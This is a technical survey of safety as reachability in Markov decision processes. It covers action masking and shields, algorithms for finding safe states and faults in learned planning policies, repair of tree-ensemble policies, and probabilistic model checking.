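# Safe-state reachability and action masking in Markov decision processes

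## Markov decision processes, applicable actions and safety as reachability

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent acting in an environment it does not fully control. At each step, the agent picks an action and the environment moves at random to its next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the chosen action. Engineers use MDPs to model robots, network protocols and games. MDPs are also the standard setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error.

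An analyst can also use the model to define an agent's safety precisely. The analyst marks the states that count as failures, such as a collision or an empty fuel tank, and asks whether the agent can reach one and how probable that is. Computer scientists call this a reachability question.

In many current systems, a neural network makes decisions by assigning a number to each action. An action mask usually limits the choice by marking which actions the agent can choose in the current state. The mask may exclude impossible actions, overly risky actions, or both. Because the mask changes which states the agent reaches, studying the network alone is not enough to determine whether the agent is safe.

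### States, actions and policies

Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, define an MDP by a finite set $S$ of states, an initial state $s_0$, a finite set $Act$ of actions and a transition function $P$. For a state $s$ and an action $a$, $P(s,a)$ is a probability distribution over next states. The function is partial, which means that it has no value for some pairs of state and action. An action is applicable in $s$ if the function does have a value there:

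$$A(s) = \{a \in Act : P(s,a) \text{ has a value}\}.$$

Other papers call such actions enabled, available or valid. Volk and colleagues use the children's board game First Orchard as their running example. The players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The game's MDP has 22,469 states, and most of them have a single applicable action. The player has a choice only when the die shows a basket, and "choose cherry" is no longer in $A(s)$ once the cherry tree is empty.

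In planning research, an action's preconditions determine whether it is applicable. *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) attaches one or more operators to each action. Each operator consists of a guard, which is a set of linear conditions on the state variables, and an update of those variables. An action is applicable when at least one of its guards holds, so a program can compute $A(s)$ by evaluating the guards in the current state.

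A much smaller MDP illustrates most of the theory. A corridor, A, leads to a ledge, B. In A, *advance* moves the agent to B and *retreat* leaves it in A. In B, *advance* takes the agent to the goal with probability 0.9 and into the drop, a failure, with probability 0.1, while *retreat* returns it to A. The action list also includes *jump*, but the model has no transition for it in either state. Runs start in A and stop at the goal or in the drop.

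A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind is memoryless and deterministic, meaning that it assigns one action to each state. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) use a wider class, in which the choice may depend on the whole path so far and may be random. Under a fixed policy, only chance determines what happens next, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain, called the induced Markov chain. Any question about the policy's safety can be answered by analysing this chain. If the policy always advances in the corridor, the induced chain moves from A to B with probability 1, and from B to the goal with probability 0.9 or to failure with probability 0.1.

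### From scores to a choice

A network that represents a policy outputs one score for each action in $Act$. In Q-learning, the score estimates the future reward that follows the action, and the trained agent takes the action with the highest score. In policy-gradient methods, the scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities from which the agent samples an action.

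The network's output layer has a fixed size, so it also scores actions that the current state does not allow. Game designers merge the actions of all states into one list (Huang and Ontañón, *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, 2020). For the video game Dota 2, this list has 1,837,080 entries, and an action picked from it at random will typically be invalid. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) adds a hardware reason for keeping the size fixed. Graphics processors are fast when they apply one operation to the entire table of states and actions, and action sets of varying size would make the table irregular. Multiplying it by a second table of zeros and ones keeps its shape.

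Write $z(s,a)$ for the score of an action, and let $m(s,a)$ be 1 if the mask permits the action and 0 if it does not. An agent that takes the highest score then follows the masked argmax,

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a\,:\,m(s,a)=1} z(s,a),$$

and an agent that samples follows the masked softmax,

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{m(s,a)\,e^{z(s,a)}}{\sum_{b \in Act} m(s,b)\,e^{z(s,b)}}.$$

Programs usually compute the second formula by replacing the logit of each forbidden action with a large negative number, such as $-10^8$, and then applying the ordinary softmax. In a small example from Huang and Ontañón, four actions with equal scores each have probability 0.25. Masking one reduces its probability to practically zero and raises the other three to 0.33 each. Masking does not change the ratios between the probabilities of the permitted actions.

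Suppose the network's scores in the corridor are 1.0 for *advance*, 0.2 for *retreat* and -1.0 for *jump* in A, and 3.5 for *jump*, 2.0 for *advance* and 1.0 for *retreat* in B. Without a mask, softmax in B gives *jump* a probability of 0.77, *advance* 0.17 and *retreat* 0.06. Masking *jump* raises the probabilities of *advance* to 0.73 and *retreat* to 0.27.

Both formulas are undefined in a state where the mask permits no action, because the argmax ranges over an empty set and the softmax divides zero by zero. Vinzent and Hoffmann provide a special "do nothing" action for this case. The shortcut of overwriting forbidden logits with a large negative number hides the problem, because when all logits get the same value, the softmax returns a uniform distribution over forbidden actions without an error message.

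A language model used as a policy outputs text, so actions and masks have to be handled differently. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) describes the state in a prompt and uses a parser to translate the model's answer into an action. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the mask in the prompt, as a list of the chess moves the model may choose from. This is weaker than masking logits, because the model can still answer with a move that is not on the list.

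### Impossible actions and dangerous actions

Two quite different grounds can lead a designer to mask an action: it has no transition in the current state, or it has one and the outcome may be disastrous. A mask that removes exactly the inapplicable actions is an applicability filter. A mask that removes actions because of their risk, computed from a model of the environment, is a shield. (Some shields override a choice after the agent has made it.)

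The literature often merges applicability and safety. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann et al., 2026) defines an action as valid if its preconditions hold and it has no catastrophic outcome, such as a step into lava. This definition is convenient for training a game-playing agent, but in a safety proof it conflates two conditions that behave differently. An applicability filter depends only on the present state, for example whether the agent is on a staircase before it descends, and removes no transition that could have occurred in the MDP. Because a shield depends on what may follow an action, sometimes many steps later, it removes transitions that could have occurred, possibly including the only way to the goal.

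Zabounidis and colleagues also argue that an invalid action is always worse than some valid alternative, because it accomplishes nothing. This is true for an agent judged by its progress. But if the agent only has to avoid failure, an action that accomplishes nothing can be the best one available. The corridor example will show what follows from this.

Masking is one of several ways to restrict an agent to safe actions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) surveys 47 works and sorts them by how they alter the agent's behaviour. Besides masking, it describes action replacement, which swaps an unsafe choice for a random safe action or one from a fail-safe controller, and action projection, which moves an unsafe choice to the nearest safe action. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, which a discrete list such as *advance*, *retreat* and *jump*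 may not have. All of these methods rely on a check that may reject a safe action but never accepts an unsafe one. The check uses an over-approximation, a simplified model that contains every real behaviour and perhaps some impossible ones, so safety in the model implies safety in reality.

### When the agent picks an inapplicable action

An unmasked agent will sometimes choose an action outside $A(s)$. The definition of an MDP doesn't specify what happens then, so the designer of the environment has to decide. Often the action has no effect and the agent may try again. Huang and Ontañón test penalties, with a reward between 0 and -1 for each invalid choice. In the model of Reboul and colleagues, an invalid action leads to an absorbing "cemetery" state, which the agent never leaves and where it earns no further reward. Zhang and colleagues apply a fixed penalty and end the run. They note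 that as the penalty grows without bound, the best policy gives forbidden actions a probability of zero, as a hard mask would. Gross and colleagues substitute a default action or raise an error. In their stock-trading task, an order to buy without enough money is treated as HOLD.

These rules for inapplicable actions affect the probability of failure. For example, when the agent in the corridor samples from the unmasked softmax and *jump* has no effect, it eventually advances from the ledge and fails with probability 0.1. If *jump* ends the run, most runs end before the agent has tried to cross, and the probability of falling into the drop is about 0.016. The probability of failure is 0.86 if the cemetery state also counts as a failure. The network and its scores are the same in all three calculations, so a safety result for an unmasked policy means little unless the reader knows the rule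 for inapplicable actions.

### Four questions about reaching failure

A failure state is one that itself violates the safety requirement. The most basic question is whether the agent can reach one. Vinzent and Hoffmann call a policy unsafe if some sequence of states leads from a permitted start state to a failure state when the policy chooses every action.

Where some danger is unavoidable, the question becomes quantitative. Heck and colleagues require that

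$$\Pr(\text{reach a failure state from } s_0) \le \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the risk limit, the highest failure probability that the specification accepts. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give a collision probability above 1% as an example of a violation. Model checkers, programs that test a mathematical model against a formal requirement, can either report the probability or compare it with a limit. In the notation of PRISM, one of the best known, `P=? [ F "error" ]` returns the probability of ever reaching a state labelled "error", and `P>0.5 [ F "error" ]` returns true or false.

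A third version sets a deadline and measures the probability of failure within $k$ steps. The PRISM manual page *The P operator* describes how to combine such a deadline with a condition that must hold until a given event occurs. The deadline matters most for agents that repeatedly take a small risk. At a risk of 0.001 per step, the probability of failure is about 1% after ten steps, 63% after a thousand, and 100% without a deadline.

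Finally, one can ask whether failure occurs before the goal. Vinzent and Hoffmann verify this reach-avoid property, in which a run stops at the goal and later events do not count. Earlier work on the same method lacked this rule, so it could classify a policy as unsafe because of a failure beyond the goal, where the policy would have stopped acting. Despite its name, the property as they define it does not require reaching the goal, so a policy that runs forever without failing satisfies it.

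All four questions concern whole runs. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that much of the work on verifying neural networks concerns single decisions instead. A typical stepwise check tests whether the network prefers "forward" for any sensor reading that noise could produce when an obstacle is straight ahead. Such checks need no model of the environment, and their tools are the most mature in the field, but they cannot rule out that a series of individually acceptable decisions ends in a collision.

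### Chance and the worst case

The transition function of an MDP assigns a probability to every outcome. Some planning models only list the possible outcomes. In Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, a state and an applicable action determine a non-empty set of next states, and a policy is safe only if no combination of outcomes leads to failure. They express this with a value that is 1 in a failure state, 0 in a goal state, and elsewhere the maximum over the successors that the policy's action allows:

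$$V^{\pi}(s) = \max_{s' \in T(s,\pi(s))} V^{\pi}(s').$$

Here $T(s,a)$ is the set of possible outcomes, and the policy is safe in $s$ if the value is 0. By this standard, an agent that advances from the ledge is unsafe even if the risk of falling were one in a million.

When the risk limit is zero, the two kinds of model give the same result. A run that fails does so after finitely many steps, and if each of those steps has a positive probability, so does the whole sequence. Failure is therefore possible exactly when its probability is above zero, so the analyst needs the exact transition probabilities only when the risk limit is above zero.

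Volk and colleagues, like most authors on model checking, use "nondeterminism" for the agent's choice between actions, which a policy resolves. Jain and colleagues also use it for the environment's choice between outcomes, which no policy controls. From here on, the word has only the second meaning, where an action has several possible outcomes without probabilities and is judged by the worst one.

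Interval MDPs specify a range for each transition probability, a middle ground between giving exact values and giving none. Volk and colleagues use one to examine how much the orchard game depends on a fair die. With every face at exactly 1/6, the best policy wins with probability 0.63. If each face may have any probability between 5/36 and 7/36, the best achievable win probability is 0.43 when the die is as unfavourable as the ranges permit and 0.80 when it is as favourable as they permit. A shift of 1/36 per face has a greater effect than the player's strategy. Failure probabilities, likewise, can be no more reliable than the transition probabilities used to compute them.

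### Whether a safe policy exists, and whether this one is safe

Heck and colleagues define two extreme values for each state, the lowest and the highest failure probability that any policy can bring about:

$$V_{\min}(s) = \inf_{\pi} \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(s \text{ leads to failure}), \qquad V_{\max}(s) = \sup_{\pi} \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(s \text{ leads to failure}).$$

If $V_{\max}(s_0)$ is within the risk limit, every policy is safe, so there is no need to check the network. If $V_{\min}(s_0)$ exceeds the limit, no policy is safe, so no mask can help. Otherwise, safety depends on the policy. In the corridor, $V_{\min}(s_0)$ is 0, since the agent can retreat forever, and $V_{\max}(s_0)$ is 0.1. Every policy is therefore safe under a limit of 0.1. Under a limit of 0.05, safe policies exist, but a particular network may or may not represent one.

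The distinction matters for assigning blame. Jain and colleagues compare a car that crashes because an object flies into it, which no driver could have prevented, with one that crashes because its policy accelerates towards a wall. Both policies are unsafe in the state in question, but a different policy could have avoided the second crash.

Papers use "unsafe state" in two senses. Vinzent and Hoffmann, and Marzari and colleagues, use it for a state in which the failure has already happened, such as a collision. The term can also mean a state from which no policy can rule out failure. A car at full speed two metres from a wall has not crashed, so it is unsafe only in the second sense. Jain and colleagues use both senses in one paper. They define unsafe states by the failure condition in their background section, but their analysis of faulty decisions refers to unsafe states for which no safe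 policy exists. Krasowski and colleagues call a state safe if it meets all the specifications, and "provably safe" if it also offers an action verified as safe.

Here, "failure state" refers to the first sense and "unsafe state" to the second. A safe state is therefore one from which some policy avoids all failure states with certainty. Ledge B is a safe state despite being close to the drop, because the agent can always retreat.

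### The corridor under different masks

The scores given earlier now lead to very different results, depending on the mask.

| Rule | Choice in A | Choice in B | Probability of failure | Probability of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask, highest score | advance | jump | 0 | 0 |
| Applicability filter, highest score | advance | advance | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Applicability filter, softmax | advance 0.69, retreat 0.31 | advance 0.73, retreat 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
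| Zero-risk mask, highest score | advance | retreat | 0 | 0 |

Without a mask, the agent advances to the ledge and picks *jump*, the highest-scoring action there. The model has no transition for *jump* in that state, so the agent stalls. Because it never falls, a verifier will correctly report that the policy is safe at any risk limit, even though the network has learned nothing about the drop. Vinzent and Hoffmann give this problem as one reason to verify policies with an applicability filter, and in their experiments adding the filter changed the verdict on a sliding-puzzle policy from safe to unsafe.

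With the filter, the agent advances from B and fails one time in ten. It is far more useful but less safe, because the safety property measures only the probability of failure. Sampling from the masked softmax does not change the eventual probability of failure, because an agent that retreats keeps returning to the ledge until it tries to cross. Sampling only delays the risk, so that within two steps the sampling agent fails with probability 0.05, compared with 0.1 for the agent that takes the highest-scoring action.

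A zero-risk mask permits an action only if all its possible outcomes are safe states. It allows *advance* in A, because B is safe, but forbids it in B, leaving only *retreat*. The agent therefore walks back and forth between the corridor and the ledge forever, avoiding failure but never reaching the goal.

A better network would not change this result. If $q$ is the probability that the agent ever attempts the crossing, it reaches the goal with probability $0.9q$ and fails with probability $0.1q$, so it can avoid all risk only by never reaching the goal. A risk limit of 0.05 allows $q = 0.5$ and a success rate of 0.45, but no memoryless policy can achieve this. If such a policy has any chance of advancing in both A and B, the agent keeps returning to the ledge until it attempts the crossing, so $q = 1$. Otherwise, $q = 0$. To attempt the crossing half the time, the agent has to toss a coin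 once and remember the result. Similarly, Heck and colleagues allow shields to depend on the history of the run because whether a risk is still acceptable can depend on the risks the agent has already taken. A mask that depends only on the current state must either forbid the crossing or permit it on every visit.

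## Finding the states from which failure can be avoided: fault analysis of learned planning policies

A zero-risk mask works only if the safe states are already known. They are easy to see in the corridor, but finding them in a planning problem with dozens of variables takes a search algorithm. Knowing the safe states also helps with testing, because it shows which decision of a learned policy caused a failure.

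Jain and colleagues built a test procedure for learned policies on this idea. It first uses fuzzing, which simulates many runs and steers the action outcomes to make the policy fail. A search algorithm then goes back through the states of each failed run and decides whether a different policy could still have avoided failure from there. The setting is nondeterministic planning, so that policy must avoid failure whatever the outcomes of its actions.

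### The value function and the unsafe region

The value $V^{\pi}(s)$ from the previous section is 1 if the policy $\pi$ can reach a failure state from $s$, and 0 otherwise. The optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the minimum of $V^{\pi}(s)$ over all policies. It is 0 in safe states and 1 in unsafe states, which make up the unsafe region.

A program can find this region without trying out every policy. It sets $V$ to 1 in the failure states and to 0 everywhere else. Then it applies an update, the backup, to all states that are neither failures nor goals until nothing changes:

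$$V(s) \leftarrow \min_{a \in A(s)} \; \max_{s' \in T(s,a)} V(s').$$

The maximum is taken over an action's outcomes, so it gives the value of the worst one, and the minimum is taken over actions because the agent can choose the best one. A state switches from 0 to 1 when each of its applicable actions has at least one outcome already at 1. After $k$ rounds, the states at 1 are those from which unlucky outcomes can cause a failure within $k$ steps, whatever the agent does. Once the updates stop, every state still at 0 either is a goal, where the run ends, or has an applicable action whose outcomes are all at 0. An agent that always takes such an action never leaves these states, so they are safe.

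The result depends on the starting values. In the corridor, the equations are $V(A) = \min\{V(B), V(A)\}$ and $V(B) = \min\{1, V(A)\}$. Setting both values to 0 satisfies them, but so does setting both to 1, because the values are defined in terms of each other. Jain and colleagues show that updates starting from 0 converge to the smallest solution, which is correct because the agent can retreat forever. The minimum must also leave out inapplicable actions. These have no outcomes, so a program that counted them as having no bad outcomes would classify far too many states as safe.

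The same computation appears in the theory of two-player games on graphs, where one player tries to reach a set of target positions and the other tries to prevent it. In planning, the environment is the first player and the agent is the second. *Games on Graphs* (2024) gives the classical result that exactly one player can force a win from each position. The winner needs no memory of earlier moves, so an agent that must avoid failure with certainty can use one fixed action per state. Crossing the ledge half the time required memory only because the risk limit was above zero.

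### Bugs and faults

*Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz et al., 2022) introduced the underlying idea of a bug, which is that a policy is to blame for a bad result only if some other policy would have done better. For safety, a state $s$ is a bug if the learned policy can fail from it ($V^{\pi}(s) = 1$) and a different policy would not ($V^*(s) = 0$).

This definition classifies too many states as bugs. If a car accelerates towards a wall, the state in which it turned a corner 27 steps earlier is also a bug, even though the turn was fine. Jain and colleagues therefore define a fault as a decision, a pair $(s, \pi(s))$ in which $s$ is safe but at least one possible outcome of $\pi(s)$ is unsafe.

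A small driving problem with six states shows the difference. The car fails if it hits the wall.

| State | Action | Possible outcomes | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | wait | Parked | |
| Parked | start | Far | ✓ |
| Far | coast | Near | |
| Far | accelerate | Near, Fast | ✓ |
| Near | brake | Parked | ✓ |
| Near | coast | Crash | |
| Fast | brake | Parked, Skid | ✓ |
| Fast | coast | Crash | |
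| Skid | brake | Crash | |
| Skid | steer | Parked, Crash | ✓ |

One possible run is Parked, Far, Fast, Skid, Crash. The last decision before the crash is to steer in Skid, but no other action there has any chance of avoiding the crash. Already in Fast, no choice of actions can guarantee that the car avoids a crash. Parked, Far and Near are all bugs, since the policy can crash from each of them even though a crash is avoidable. The only fault is accelerating in Far, three steps before the crash.

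Every failed run that starts in a safe state contains a fault, because at some point it must pass from a safe state to an unsafe one. It may contain several faults. For example, braking in Fast can succeed and return the car to Parked, after which the policy starts again and makes the same mistake. Jain and colleagues work backwards from the end of each failed run and store what they learn about each state for later checks to reuse.

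### Backward propagation

Repeated backups recompute the value of every state in every round. Backward propagation gets the same result with less work by following transitions in reverse from the failure states. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, adapt it from an algorithm for reachability games and call it Prop-U. It keeps a list of unsafe states, which at first contains only the failure states, and repeats these steps until the list is empty:

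1. Remove a state from the list.
2. Mark every action, in any state, that has the removed state among its possible outcomes.
3. If this leaves a state without unmarked applicable actions, record that state as unsafe and add it to the list.

In the driving problem, the algorithm finishes after three rounds.

| Removed from the list | Newly marked actions | Newly unsafe state |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | coast in Near, coast in Fast, brake and steer in Skid | Skid |
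| Skid | brake in Fast | Fast |
| Fast | accelerate in Far | none |

Far remains safe because coasting is still unmarked there. The unsafe region consists of Crash, Skid and Fast. The marks also identify the fault, which is the one marked action that the learned policy takes in a safe state.

The program can detect when a state has no unmarked actions left by keeping a counter for each state, as *Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (2008) does for the same kind of backward computation. The algorithm then handles each transition at most once. Let $m$ be the number of actions summed over all states, and $b$ the largest number of outcomes that any action has. The worst-case running time is proportional to $bm$, which is the number of transitions if every action has $b$ outcomes. Schmalz and Jain think it unlikely that any algorithm can do better in the worst case.

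Backward propagation nevertheless fails on their benchmarks, some of which have 80 integer variables with values up to 70, allowing more than $10^{147}$ combinations. A short formula such as "the truck is past the end of the line" describes so many failure states that the program runs out of memory while listing them, before the first round. Schmalz and Jain also tried binary decision diagrams, which store a large set of states as a compressed graph. The diagrams could hold the failure states, but they too outgrew the memory after a few rounds of propagation. Most of the states that backward propagation processes may be irrelevant to the state under examination.

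### TarjanSafe

Jain and colleagues developed TarjanSafe, an algorithm that searches forwards, depth-first, from the state being checked. It takes the first applicable action and examines each of its outcomes in the same way. If an outcome is unsafe, it moves on to the next action, and if no action is left, it records the state as unsafe. As soon as all the outcomes of one action pass, it accepts the state and skips the remaining actions.

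When the search reaches a state that it is still examining, it has found a cycle. It provisionally accepts the state as safe, because cycling forever avoids failure, but the state may later prove unsafe. To track which results depend on such provisional answers, TarjanSafe uses Tarjan's 1972 method for finding strongly connected components, which are groups of states that can all reach one another. It permanently records a state as safe only if the search entered the component at that state, because only then does the result no longer depend on an unfinished check.

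If the search starts in Far and tries the actions in the order of the table, it goes to Near, brakes to reach Parked, and finds that waiting leads back to Parked. This shows that Far is safe after the search has visited only three states, without visiting Fast, Skid or Crash. In the best case, TarjanSafe visits only the states that the smallest safe policy can reach.

Schmalz and Jain constructed an example on which TarjanSafe takes exponential time. The start state has one action with two possible outcomes, which form the first layer. Each state in a layer has one action, which may lead to either state of the next layer. Both states of the last layer lead to a final state, which leads back to the start. With $d$ layers, the model has $2d+2$ states and no failures, so all of them are safe. But they all belong to one component, which the search entered at the start state, so it cannot record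 any of the others as safe until it has finished. Whenever it reaches a state by a new path, it explores everything after that state again. There are $2^d$ paths from the start to the final state, and TarjanSafe follows every one, so with 20 layers it follows 1,048,576 paths through a model of only 42 states.

The paper states the worst case as at least proportional to $2^m$. The example has $m = 2d+2$ actions, so it proves a weaker but still exponential bound of $2^d = 2^{m/2-1}$.

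### Policy iteration

Schmalz and Jain's own algorithm, iPI (improved policy iteration), also searches forwards, but it expands each state at most once per pass. It stores a value of 1 for states it knows to be unsafe and 0 for all others, including those it has not yet examined. A pass works as follows:

1. Starting from the state in question, follow the first action in a given order and examine its outcomes.
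2. If an outcome has value 1, try the next action. If the search has already seen an outcome during this pass, treat it as "maybe safe" and do not expand it again.
3. If every action of a state has an unsafe outcome, set the state's value to 1 for good.
4. At the end of the pass, stop if the starting state has value 1 (it is unsafe) or if the pass met no unsafe state (the policy it followed is safe). Otherwise, begin another pass with the stored values.

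The layered example takes a single pass, with one visit to each of the $2d+2$ states.

Further passes are necessary because a "maybe safe" label can become outdated. Suppose one action at the start leads to P and another leads to Q. P's only action leads to Q or to failure, and Q's only action leads back to P. The search enters P, continues to Q and accepts Q because it has already seen P. It then finds that P can lead to failure and marks P as unsafe. Back at the start, it tries the action that leads to Q and accepts it because it has already seen Q. The resulting policy goes from Q to P and can fail. The second pass corrects this because P now has value 1, so Q and then the start are marked as unsafe too.

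Every pass before the last marks at least one new state, so with $n$ states there are at most $n$ passes.

| Algorithm | Best case, if a safe policy exists | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Backward propagation | number of failure states | $bm$ |
| TarjanSafe | states reached by the smallest safe policy | exponential |
| iPI | states reached by the smallest safe policy | $bmn$ |

The entries give the order of growth. For an unsafe starting state, each algorithm can stop early, sometimes after one or two steps.

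### What the experiments found

Jain and colleagues tested neural policies on 13 benchmark domains and variants. These included Blocksworld, sliding-tile puzzles, a logistics problem called Beluga, control tasks such as balancing a pole, and a new group in which a truck carries packages along a line and must not overrun its ends. They trained some policies with Q-learning and reused others from earlier work. For each benchmark where they trained new policies, they picked the best-performing unsafe one. The results are therefore about diagnosing unsafe policies and do not estimate how common such policies are.

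Deciding whether a state was safe usually took a fraction of a second. Ordinary value iteration almost always exceeded its 12 GB of memory while constructing the state space. TarjanSafe was the fastest method overall, although LRTDP, an established search algorithm for MDPs, did slightly better on the hardest proofs that a state was unsafe. TarjanSafe found at least one fault in 86% of the failed runs, and almost always exactly one. This helps anyone inspecting or repairing a policy, because they can usually trace a long failed run to a single decision.

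Schmalz and Jain then compared TarjanSafe with iPI on larger versions of these benchmarks and found no significant difference. The iPI variants solved almost every problem within a second. Safe states often had a short cycle nearby that avoided failure, and proving a state unsafe did not require a deep search.

The exception was Flappy Bird, a new benchmark that Schmalz and Jain modelled on the layered example. A bird moves up or down past fixed obstacles and may also advance to the right with each move. At the right edge it returns to the left, so a safe policy circles forever and many paths lead through the same positions. In safe states, TarjanSafe's running time grew exponentially compared with iPI's. In unsafe states the two performed alike, because proving a state unsafe does not require examining all paths. Since the benchmark was designed to provoke the worst case, it doesn't show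 how often that case arises in practice. But iPI is the better default because it is nearly as fast where TarjanSafe does well.

They also varied the order in which iPI considers actions. Sorting the actions by the learned policy's preferences was no better than using the order in the model file, and the sorting took extra time.

### Safety within a few deviations

To measure how much a safe policy must differ from the learned one, Jain and colleagues call a state $r$-safe if some safe policy departs from the learned policy at most $r$ times on any run from that state. If a state is a bug but also 1-safe, changing one decision per run is enough to avoid the failure.

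To compute this, they charge for deviations. Let $c(s,a)$ be 1 if $a$ differs from the learned policy's choice and 0 otherwise. Failure states cost $r+1$, goal states cost 0, and for all other states

$$J(s) = \min_{a \in A(s)} \Big( c(s,a) + \max_{s' \in T(s,a)} J(s') \Big).$$

A state is $r$-safe exactly when the smallest solution gives it a cost of at most $r$. TarjanSafe can also check whether a state is $r$-safe if it tracks how many deviations are still allowed during the search.

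Because the definition counts deviations along a run, a small correction to the policy can count as infinitely many deviations. In the driving problem, replacing "accelerate" with "coast" in Far makes the whole policy safe. The car then loops from Far to Near to Parked and back, deviating from the original policy on every lap, so Far is not $r$-safe for any finite $r$. If the run ended at Parked, Far would be 1-safe.

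In the experiments, many bugs were not 1-safe, and those that were took longer to confirm under the restriction because the search could no longer use cycles that contained a deviation. Showing that a state is not 1-safe almost always took much less computation than showing that it is unsafe, since there are far fewer alternatives to rule out. However, a state that is not 1-safe may still be safe under a policy that deviates more often.

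### Repairing the faults

Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, use the detected faults to change the policy. They work with tree ensembles instead of neural networks, and they train each ensemble of 20 trees to imitate a neural policy. A decision tree tests the state variables against a series of thresholds and ends at a leaf, which holds one score per action. The ensemble adds up the scores of its trees, and the policy takes the applicable action with the highest total.

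Trees are easier to repair because a given state activates only one leaf in each of them, whereas any weight in a neural network may affect any decision. For a set $F$ of faults, an optimisation program looks for new leaf scores $\nu'$ that differ as little as possible in total from the old scores $\nu$, under the condition that the faulty action no longer wins:

$$\min \lVert \nu' - \nu \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{l \in L(s)} \nu'_{l,a} < \max_{a' \in A(s)\setminus\{a\}} \; \sum_{l \in L(s)} \nu'_{l,a'} \quad \text{for all } (s,a) \in F,$$

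where $L(s)$ is the set of leaves that $s$ activates. Sometimes this has no solution. If two states activate the same leaves, each has the same two applicable actions, and a different one of these is faulty in each state, no choice of scores can satisfy both conditions. The program then adds a tree that separates the two states.

The condition excludes the faulty action but does not require its replacement to be safe, so Cascioli and colleagues repeat the process. They search for failed runs, locate the faults, repair them together with all earlier ones, and finally call a verifier, which may prove the policy safe or supply another failed run. Given unlimited time and memory, the loop is guaranteed to end with a safe policy if the state space is finite and all start states are safe.

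In practice, they set a 72-hour limit. The table gives the percentage of start states from which the policy was unsafe and the percentage of runs that reached the goal, before and after the repairs.

| Benchmark | Unsafe starts | Runs reaching the goal | Result of verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga, 5 jigs | 100 → 0 | 69.4 → 100 | safe |
| One-way line, large | 100 → 1.2 | 0 → 98.8 | timeout |
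| Follow Car | 22.4 → 0 | 77.6 → 100 | out of memory |
| Two-way line, icy, small | 100 → 0 | 17.2 → 13.8 | safe |
| Blocksworld, variant CA | 1.3 → 0 | 91.8 → 37.3 | timeout |

The verifiers proved six of the repaired policies safe. Where they did not finish, a figure of 0 means only that the evaluation found no unsafe start state among the up to 10,000 it used. Cascioli and colleagues conclude that making the policies safe did not make them reach the goal less often, except in Blocksworld, where the repaired policies began to move in cycles. Their figures also show a small drop for the icy two-way line. In most other cases, the policies reached the goal at least as often as before, as one would expect when failures had been stopping them.

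The repairs also helped in states outside the fault set. For comparison, Cascioli and colleagues corrected the same faults by adding trees that each lower the score of one action in one exact state. On the large one-way line, correcting 11,349 faults this way left 95.3% of the start states unsafe, against 1.2% with the adjusted leaves. Adjusting a leaf affects every state that activates it, and many of those states evidently had the same problem.

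*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) presents ReachECO, a program that repairs controllers for continuous control tasks. It divides the state space into cells with one action each and over-approximates the motion of the car or robot. When the analysis finds a possible failure, ReachECO searches for other actions that keep the system safe up to that point. If there are none, it goes back one step and tries again with a longer horizon. It can also record regions from which failure cannot be avoided, and so learn parts of the unsafe region. In an adaptive cruise control task, verification and repair took 163 seconds on average without this record, 29 seconds with it, and 3 seconds when the program was given the exact unsafe region at the start.

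In another task, a controller for a simulated car had no failures in 1,000 sampled runs, yet the analysis could not certify it. After ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, the analysis certified the controller. Some of those cells may already have been harmless, since an over-approximation includes motions that the car cannot make.

### The objection from unlikely outcomes

All the fault definitions here treat a one-in-a-million outcome the same as a likely one. Cascioli and colleagues raise this objection themselves, with the example of someone who risks a meteorite strike by crossing a road. By the worst-case standard, crossing may be a fault, and "repairing" it means never reaching the other side.

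They answer that their method is for users who want safety as a hard constraint in problems where a safe policy exists. Any policy that satisfies these users must then avoid every fault, regardless of the probabilities. Twelve of their 13 benchmark domains meet the condition. They also argue that even where complete safety is impossible, users can demand it wherever it is available. Their example is that nobody can guarantee safe driving on icy roads, but a driver should still stop at red lights.

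This defence is reasonable for rules like the red light, but it leaves unsafe states without guidance. Once the car in the driving problem is in Fast, coasting leads to a certain crash and braking may save it. Neither action is a fault, because the state is already unsafe, and both have the same value of 1. In the thirteenth domain, a version of the one-way line with icy roads, no safe policy exists, so all the start states remained unsafe after the repairs. The verifier then found a failed run that contained no fault, so the loop had nothing left to correct.

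Leaving out probabilities also means that the modeller decides which outcomes are too unlikely to matter without writing down a threshold. Crossing the road is unsafe if the modeller lists a meteorite strike among the outcomes, but may be perfectly safe otherwise.

Cascioli and colleagues suggest setting a limit $B > 0$ on the failure probability. A fault would then be a decision after which the agent can no longer keep this probability within $B$. This definition requires numerical failure probabilities instead of zeros and ones. Their repair method would work unchanged, but they leave the harder problems of finding such faults and verifying the result to future work.

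## Computing the probability of failure: the model checkers PRISM and Storm

Defining faults with a risk limit above zero requires knowing the lowest failure probability the agent can still achieve from each state. Probabilistic model checkers compute this from a description of an MDP. According to *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the two main ones are PRISM and Storm. They can also compute the highest failure probability that any policy can cause, and the failure probability of a particular policy.

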